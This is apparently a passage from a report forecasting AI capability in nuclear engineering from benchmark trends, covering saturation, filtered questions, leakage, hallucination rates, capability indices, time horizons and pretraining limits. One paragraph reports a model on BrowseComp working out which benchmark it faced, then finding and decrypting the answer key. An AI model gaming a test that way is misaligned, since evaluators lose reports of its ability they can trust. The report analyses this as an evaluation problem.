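The median of these four times is between 14 and 25 months, depending on when models reach 90% on Humanity's Last Exam. This roughly matches the claim that a gap will be gone in a year or two. But four tests are a small sample, and the times range from zero to more than three years. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* also puts the useful life of each major test at one to two years, although by its own dates MMLU lasted more than three.

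Models' scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated. The test has no expert baseline, but this hardly matters now that scores are so close to the maximum.

The expert baselines measure different things. MMLU's developers estimated theirs partly from the top human scores on the original exams. For GPQA Diamond, OpenAI recruited specialists with doctorates, who scored about 70%. The paper that introduced the test reports 81%, but its researchers had selected the Diamond questions partly because specialists answered them correctly, which inflates the figure. If the baseline were 81%, models would have passed it only about three months later.

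The 90% on Humanity's Last Exam is for specialists answering questions in their own fields, and no single person would come close to it on the whole exam. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though the researchers matched the questions to each virologist's specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored almost twice as high but still got more than half of the questions wrong, so a model can outscore experts and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

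GPQA Diamond is the closest of these tests to nuclear engineering, because it includes graduate-level physics and chemistry. GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on it, but only 66.5% on the numeric textbook exercises in NuclearQAv2. GPT-5.2 may be weaker at nuclear engineering, but such a large difference makes it more likely that the flaws in NuclearQAv2 lowered its score.

The general tests cannot measure nuclear knowledge directly. Humanity's Last Exam would have 25 questions per subject if its questions were spread evenly over 100 subjects, and a score of 50% on 25 questions has a sampling error of about 20 points either way.

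### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Live Science reports that the models failed about 13,000 of the more than 70,000 questions submitted. Specialists then reviewed these, and the final exam kept 2,500 of them.

This filter can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose two equally good models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly but make different mistakes. If researchers keep only the 400 questions that the first model failed, its score on the new test is zero. The second model might answer 160 of them correctly and score 40%. If it came out a few months after the first, its score would look like a big improvement.

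DeepSeek R1 allows a rough check on the size of this effect. It came out in January 2025, after the researchers had collected the questions, so they could not have used it as a filter, yet it still scored under 10%. The filter therefore probably explains only a few points of the later rise to 59%. GPQA Diamond supports this conclusion, because scores on it also rose quickly even though it did not exclude questions that models could answer.

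The filter may have had a larger effect on the highest score a perfect model could get. A question with a wrong reference answer nearly always passes the filter, because a model that answers it correctly will not match the answer key. If 1% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong reference answers, those 700 questions would be about 5% of the 13,000 that stumped the models. If 3% had wrong answers, the share would be about 16%. The specialists' review will have removed some of these errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports that the developers also paid the public to find mistakes and removed the ones that people correctly flagged by March 2025.

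Some errors remained. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. If that is even roughly right, neither specialists nor a perfect model could score 90% on those parts of the exam. So if scores later level off at 75%, for example, models might have learned nearly everything the exam can measure.

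In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. This should make scores more accurate, but it also interrupts the series of scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If other evaluators do the same, nobody may record when models pass the original expert baseline.

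### Famous tests and leaked answers

Once a test is famous, developers have a reason to train for it. Training on large amounts of similar material may be enough to raise scores, even without using the test's own questions.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of video-game puzzles on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10% in July 2026, may be an example. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The newer model may be far better at learning unfamiliar games in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games. Either way, the score weakens the argument that ARC-AGI-3 had exposed a lasting limit.

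Models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. These had no answer key to train on or memorise, so the rise in FrontierMath scores must reflect a good deal of real ability. Nuclear engineering has no equally clear check of real ability, and few developers have a commercial reason to prepare for a test of it. To the extent that targeted training has raised general scores, nuclear scores will lag behind. But a gap might close within months if a developer decided to work on it.

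Leakage is a simpler problem. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so they may appear, with their answers, in models' training data. The exam's developers keep a private set of questions to detect this. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably memorised some of the answers or been trained too closely on the public set.

A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. After a long search, the model worked out which benchmark the question came from, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Scores with tools are therefore harder to trust than scores without them. Tools added 5.5 points to Claude Mythos 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and that gain could come from legitimate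 research, leaked answers or both.

Evaluators have responded by keeping more questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or held-out answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, uses unpublished questions to test knowledge of chemistry and biology. In December 2025, it reported that in both subjects the best models had overtaken specialists with doctorates. This is some of the best evidence that models have really gained scientific knowledge, since leaked answers are much less likely to explain the result.

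### Tests on which scores stayed low

People hear more about tests on which scores rise quickly. A company announcing a new model has little reason to mention a test on which it scored no better than the previous model, and journalists have little reason to write about that test. A list of well-known tests will therefore make progress look faster and more even than it is.

Scores have stayed low on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, OpenAI's internal set of research engineering problems, each of which delayed a real project by more than a day. Kirgis reports that in March 2026 the best model solved 8.3% of them and the typical score was about 4%. The questions are not public, and Kirgis notes that OpenAI has an incentive to start with a low score so it can show dramatic improvement later. The figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

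A more recent example is a test of professional tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 client files, and a model has to notice issues that the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, passed on 4.8%. To pass, a model had to meet 95% of the grading criteria, so useful work with a few flaws would fail. The scores are from a single point in time, so they don't show how fast models are improving.

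The best score on CritPt, a set of unpublished research-level physics problems, more than doubled in the first half of 2026. At the start of the year, the best model solved 11.6% of the original 71 problems, and several models solved none. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 28.6%. This rise is a reason to doubt that the low scores in January reflected a lasting weakness, though most of the problems were still unsolved. In October, Artificial Analysis moved to a harder selection of 40 problems, so later scores are not directly comparable with these.

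There are few well-documented cases of a score staying low for years, partly because people stop running unpopular tests. The known low scores are mostly on long, open-ended tasks. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) quotes the exam's makers as saying that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously. Score histories are therefore most useful for forecasting how well models will recall nuclear facts and solve set calculations. They are only indirect evidence of how well models will work with simulation software or in a plant.

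### Getting the answer right every time

Most of these scores are the share of questions a model answers correctly on one attempt. An engineer may also want to know whether the model would still be right if someone repeated the question or reworded it.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave them to 18 models several times.

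The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants of a question, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one scored only 18.6% on this strict measure.

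Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% follows from the stricter rule. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, so the results don't suggest that the best models have a separate problem with consistency. A plant that needed four correct answers in a row 99% of the time would need a model that was right on about 99.75% of single questions.

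Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This could be a serious weakness in a plant, where a lot of information is in piping diagrams, scanned drawings and photographs of gauges. A model that can explain how a valve works may still misread which side of a pump the valve is on.

The selection problem applies to this exam too. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts in May and June 2026. That made the exam harder than a random set of easy questions, but it also made some improvement likely as new models came out. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before the November launch.

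Earlier evidence on consistency was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton repeatedly gave models the same tasks from GAIA, a test of reasoning and web research. Newer models were much more accurate, but their overall consistency had hardly changed. Their success or failure on a repeated task became somewhat more predictable, but this improved more slowly than accuracy. The steps they took and the cost of the work varied about as much as before.

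Variation in the steps matters less if the answer is always right. But in a nuclear plant, another engineer often has to check how someone reached a result, and a calculation is harder to review if the model uses a different method each time.

### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

Ordinary scoring gives a model zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", but the two are very different for an engineer. An engineer who asks for a pipe's pressure limit and gets "I don't know" will look it up, but a wrong figure may end up in a calculation.

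AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, measures the difference. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. Kirgis reports that more capable models tend to have higher rates. For example, GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than GPT-5.2, and extra reasoning seemed to increase the rate further.

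A better model can have a higher hallucination rate and still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose an older model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 60%. It gives wrong answers to 36 of the remaining 60. A newer model that gets 70 right and has a rate of 80% gives wrong answers to 24 of the remaining 30. The newer model is worse at declining questions it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers because there are fewer such questions.

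Real models also differ a lot in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. At the beginning of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 58%. Gemini therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions and Claude to about 33%, so an engineer might reasonably have preferred Claude even though it gave fewer correct answers.

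The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. The two models scored about 13 and 10. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June 2026, which Artificial Analysis reports was seven points above the previous leader. Fable cannot have answered more than 30% of the questions incorrectly, because a model that answers every question needs 70% correct and 30% wrong to score 40. The gain over the previous leader came mainly from higher accuracy, so it was due more to knowing more facts than to declining to answer more often.

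Such progress may help less with questions about a particular plant's unpublished documents. If the model has not been given them, the number of wrong answers depends mostly on how often it declines to answer instead of guessing.

Some newer models are less overconfident than earlier ones. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, its developers found that models were systematically overconfident. Kirgis and colleagues later asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each attempt at a reasoning and web search test. Older models were overconfident at every confidence level, but GPT-5.4 and the newest Claude models were not consistently overconfident at any. GPT-5.4 was sometimes underconfident, reporting 25% confidence on tasks it got right 75% of the time. An engineer who checked all of its low-confidence answers would waste a lot of time, but would be safer than with a model that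 was confidently wrong.

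## Fitting a trend to test scores and extending it

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about three percentage points a month between January 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would pass the maximum of 100% in August 2027, so the trend can't stay linear. The forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fits instead.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

Most tests contain a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. A weak model can answer only the easiest, and making it slightly better adds few correct answers. Once its ability reaches the level of the typical question, the same improvement adds many. When only the hardest questions are left, the score rises slowly again, so a plot of score against ability looks like a stretched S.

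Converting the scores to log-odds turns this curve into something close to a straight line. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, because there are as many right answers as wrong ones. At 90% there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.2. At 98.8% there are about 81 for every wrong one, and the log-odds are 4.4. On this scale, going from 90% to 98.8% is as big a step as going from 50% to 90%.

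A line fitted to the log-odds of test scores cannot predict a score above 100%, but real progress may not follow it. If a test contained only school questions and research problems, scores would rise, stay flat for a long time, and then rise again. A line fitted to the first rise would predict the second far too early.

### One scale for models and tests

Individual tests saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one long series with a simple formula:

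score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

Each model has one value of C for all tests, and each test has one D and one α for all models. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

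Forecasts depend heavily on the slope. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula gives GPT-4o 28% and GPT-5 93%, a gain of 65 points. If the slope is 1, the scores are 44% and 66%, a gain of about 21 points.

Taking log-odds undoes the logistic function, so the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D). If capability rises at a steady rate, the log-odds rise steadily too, at α times that rate.

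Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula contains no dates, so a steady rise in capability was not built into it. Frontier capability still rose roughly in a straight line. The yearly rise was 0.55 units (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

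Describing each model's ability with a single number is a simplification. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. A model could likewise score lower on nuclear engineering than its general ability would predict.

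Progress also appeared to speed up during the period. When the researchers allowed the trend line to bend once, it fit best with the bend in April 2024, rising 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. They are cautious about this result because, in simulated data where progress was steady, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

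Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and Denain work, publishes a regularly updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum.

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the index between December 2021 and December 2025 and also found one in April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that and 15.5 points a year after. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 and 13 to 18 points, so the two rates are probably different. The date of the bend is less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis uses only 17 models, those that set a new record when they were released.

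The index has since risen even faster. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154 points, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 set a new one of 174. Extending the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro would have given about 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the new record as above the pre-GPT-6 Astra trend for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

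Part of the five-point difference may come from changes in how Epoch AI calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better estimates of uncertainty. The method has to replace scores of 100%, which have infinite log-odds, with something slightly lower, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the choice of replacement affects the results. This weakness matters more as more models get perfect scores.

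Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection to any such index. Lewis argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. Lewis believes no such scale exists for AI, because every measure captures something related to capability rather than capability itself. This is a good reason not to read 20 index points as a fixed quantity of intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to forecasting scores on a particular test. Such a forecast only requires a scale on which past scores have moved regularly and a reason to expect that pattern to continue.

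### Two extrapolations worked through

Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of the method because its early scores were low and rose steadily. The best score rose from 8.3% in January 2025 (log-odds of −2.40) to 48.4% in February 2026 (log-odds of −0.06). That is a gain of 2.34 in log-odds over 13 months, or 0.18 a month. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 2.26 above the February 2026 level. At 0.18 a month, models would reach it in 12 to 13 months, around March 2027.

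The line predicts 66% for June 2026, but Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% that month. Sampling error on 2,500 questions is only about two points either way, so progress was probably slower than the line predicts. Redrawing the line from January 2025 to June 2026 delays the projected date for reaching 90% by about two months, to May 2027. Using only the pace since February delays it to November 2027.

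Wrong reference answers could also explain the shortfall. If they capped the achievable score on the exam at 70%, models would never reach 90%, and the right measure of progress would be the log-odds of a model's score as a share of that 70%. On this measure, progress was almost exactly as fast after February 2026 as before it. FutureHouse's estimate of errors in the chemistry and biology answers makes such a ceiling conceivable, at least for those subjects. But one disappointing score is weak evidence for a ceiling, and a single reliable score above 70% would rule out a ceiling at that level.

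The same calculation gives a very different answer for nuclear engineering. On NuclearQAv2, OpenAI's models improved from 72.5% to 78.9% in the 22 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The log-odds rose from 0.97 to 1.32, a gain of 0.35. Reaching 90% requires a further gain of 0.88, which at the same pace would take 55 months, until October 2030.

This date is very imprecise. If the sampling errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.53, which would put the wait between three and almost ten years. Both models answered the same questions, so the real range is somewhat narrower, but it would still be too wide for planning.

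A ceiling on scores would be a bigger problem for the extrapolation than imprecision. If label errors limit a perfect model to 82%, GPT-5.4 has already reached 96% of the maximum, and the extrapolation is meaningless because no model will score 90% in 2030 or later.

The table below gives the same calculation for other tests. It shows how fast the log-odds of the best score rose, assuming that a perfect model would score 100% on every test. For NuclearQAv2, it uses the scores of the two OpenAI models.

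| Test | Period | Scores | Log-odds gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% to 98% | 5.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 to June 2026 | 8.3% to 59.0% | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 to June 2026 | 39% to 94.1% | 1.2 |
| MMLU | September 2020 to December 2023 | 44% to 90% | 0.75 |
| NuclearQAv2 | May 2024 to March 2026 | 72.5% to 78.9% | 0.19 |

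The fastest rate is about 30 times the slowest. This is partly because the periods differ, with most of the MMLU data coming from before the general speed-up of 2024. The slopes of the tests also differ, and developers have worked harder on mathematics than on other subjects. A forecaster therefore can't copy a single "general trend" from one test to another. Even if capability rises steadily, the forecaster has to know the slope of the new test to predict its scores.

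### Which curve to extend

Fitting a straight line to log-odds or to an index assumes a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that assumption by comparing eight curves on four measures. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one was a line with at most one bend. The other five grew ever faster, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

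The four measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. To see which curve forecast best, the researchers fitted each curve to only the early data and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the following six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a much stricter test than checking which curve passes closest to the points, because a flexible curve can fit past scores well and still forecast badly.

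On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on a growth rate. Curves that look similar over six months can differ widely after two years, which is the period that matters for the claim about nuclear energy.

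Scores on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line forecast them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have invested most. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in subjects without these advantages. The same reservation applies to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The acceleration was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers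 easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

Nuclear engineering includes both kinds of work. A computer can check a calculation of how much heat a spent fuel assembly gives off, but it cannot easily check whether an engineer's case for keeping an ageing pipe in service is sound.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has no maximum, because there is always a longer task. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. For each model, they fitted an S-curve of success against the logarithm of the time people needed for the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

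In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the estimates using 228 tasks, up from 170. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend begins. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at each rate.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 300 times |

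Claude Mythos has a 50% horizon of around 17 hours. At the slowest of these rates, the horizon would grow in two years to about 220 hours, or between five and six weeks of full-time work. At the fastest, it would grow to roughly 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, but treats it as temporary and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

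The horizons of individual models are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks. METR measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, however, the slope could also be wrong, and the public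 data are not enough to check whether it did.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models moved through much of this easier range during 2024, when their horizons rose from about 7 minutes in April to 39 in December. Part of the speed-up measured that year may therefore come from using task length as the scale. This probably does not explain all of the speed-up, because the Epoch index, which is not based on task length, also starts rising faster at about the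 same time.

Almost everything known about time horizons comes from software and related research tasks. Horizons calculated from WeirdML have doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's rate, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. Horizons may therefore grow at similar rates on different sets of tasks even when their lengths differ.

Models do worse where success depends on judgement. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one date, so they don't show whether models are also improving more slowly at such tasks.

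Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models' performance on real work lags behind the extrapolations, even in software. Data from inside OpenAI show that the length of task its models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, and the result depends partly on which tasks employees choose to give the models. But these were tasks that people needed done, and the work in an engineering office would be similarly messy.

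### Whether the general trend covers nuclear questions

No capability index exists for nuclear engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes only for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. But six of the models tested on NuclearQAv2 also have a score on Epoch's general index, which allows a rough check of whether NuclearQAv2 scores rise with general scores.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | NuclearQAv2 score |
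|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 111 | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 117 | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 119 | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 128 | 72.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 140 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 78.4% |

The first five models are in the same order on both measures. As far as is known, nobody trained these models specially for nuclear engineering, so their knowledge of the subject seems to have come with general ability. The matching order is weak evidence for this, since almost any test in English would rank Mistral 7B below GPT-4o. Some of the index values are also very uncertain, and Mistral's formatting probably lowered its nuclear score.

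The pattern does not hold between gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5.2. The index rises by 12 points, or nearly ten months of progress at the rate since 2024, but the nuclear score does not rise at all. Nuclear scores could have a ceiling just above 80%. It could also be that the nuclear test was run with reasoning turned off, while the index value is for GPT-5.2 at its highest level of reasoning.

Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, the estimate of how strongly the nuclear score responds to progress depends on assumptions about guessing and the highest achievable score. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, capability rose by about one unit on the formula's scale, while the log-odds of the nuclear score rose by 0.32. That implies a slope of 0.32, which is unusually low and only a third of WinoGrande's. For WeirdML, Epoch AI corrected scores for guessing and for the highest achievable result before fitting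 a curve. The same correction for NuclearQAv2, with 30% for guessing and a maximum of 82%, gives a slope of about 1.1, close to WinoGrande's.

Anyone who wants a forecast now has to use the rate of improvement on another test, and the choice of test makes a big difference. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scored 63% on the hardest open-ended questions in the Electric Power Research Institute's test of power-sector knowledge. At NuclearQAv2's apparent rate, the best model would score 71% in August 2027. At MMLU's rate it would score 88%, and at GPQA Diamond's 95%. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice and covers sciences that developers care about more, so 95% is probably too optimistic. NuclearQAv2's rate is probably too low, for the reasons above. A score of about 85 to 90% seems a sensible guess, provided few of the reference answers are wrong.

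If a dozen models already scored on the index took a nuclear test with a reliable answer key, their results would be enough to estimate the test's difficulty and slope. Extending the index's trend would then give a forecast of scores on the test, but only for general models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field, so a model that a utility has fine-tuned on reactor questions could do much better than the forecast.

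The general trend is a reasonable starting point for recall of nuclear facts and textbook calculations, with a margin of error of several years. It is a weaker guide to long engineering analyses, because the measured time horizons come from software tasks. No one has published a series of scores for planning a refuelling shutdown or judging whether a worn component is fit for service, so forecasters have no trend to extend.

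## Whether the growth can last two more years

Extending a trend to 2028 assumes that whatever has been raising scores will keep raising them. Five inputs account for most of the rise: more computing power for training, more training text, more reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), more computation before each answer, and developers' use of AI to speed up their own research. Any of these could reach a limit before the end of 2028.

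### The pretraining record

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers track the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A developer gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this value over a large amount of text.

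In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

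*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, at about 0.156 a year.

OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though it does not know which ones. Starting from 0.76, models would reach that range in about six months at the recent rate, but not until after 2028 at the older rate.

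Both the older and the recent rate may be unusual. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. If this is right, the older rate was unusually low and the recent one reflects a temporary catch-up. The average over the whole period, about 0.06 a year, would then be a better guide, and at that rate models would reach 0.70 around the end of 2027.

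The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern about this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but doubts that it explains the result. One possible cause is that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some of the earlier progress.

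Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI does not know where the floor is. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly, although OpenAI expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability.

### Computing power and money

With more computing power, developers can train larger models on more text, which lowers the loss. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as many in under three years. At that pace, a frontier model in 2026 would have needed about 100 times as much computing as GPT-4.

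Many recent models have needed far less computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on a post by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, under five times the estimate for GPT-4. The largest models may have taken more, but much of the recent progress must still have come from using computing power better.

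There may be plenty of room left for such improvements. The AI company Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one fiftieth of the computing power, for around $0.5 million. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that a run costing about $4 million then beat every public open-weight base model at predicting text. Doing the same with DeepSeek's method would have cost more than $100 million.

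Money is unlikely to run out by 2028 if revenue keeps growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Even the 2024 rate would increase revenue about tenfold in two years. The argument that growth will become unaffordable is stronger for the years around 2030, when another step up in scale might require a company with a trillion dollars in annual revenue.

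Hardware could cause delays sooner. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, expects companies to finish only a fraction of the installations in 2028 and most in 2029. Until then, OpenAI might be unable to offer the next size of model to all its users. Google and Anthropic are better placed because they can use Google's chips.

Power and memory chips also take time to get. A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and connecting one to the grid can take years. Companies therefore have to arrange now for much of the power and memory they will use in 2028, and a shortage would probably delay data centres and lead to smaller models. METR's researchers at Anthropic saw no sign that a lack of computing power would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but that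 covers only the first of the two years.

### Training text

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, a fiftyfold increase in four years. The usable stock of public text written by people is perhaps 300 trillion tokens, though it could be a third of that or three times as much. At that pace of growth, training sets would reach the size of the whole stock in 2027, or between 2026 and 2028 given the uncertainty about its size. The supply of text is the limit on growth that falls most clearly within the two years.

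Developers can respond to a shortage of text by training models to learn more from the same text, reusing it, or having models write new material. This seems to be working so far, since OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, when text should have started to run short. METR also saw no evidence at Anthropic that a lack of data would hold back progress over the next year.

But OpenAI measured its loss on code, which is a special case because companies keep producing more of it and a computer can test whether it works. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training material. A model trained on more code could get better at predicting OpenAI's programs without learning anything about reactors. Someone could check whether models are also improving at predicting nuclear engineering text by measuring the loss of successive open-weight models on reports that have never been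 public.

### Reinforcement learning

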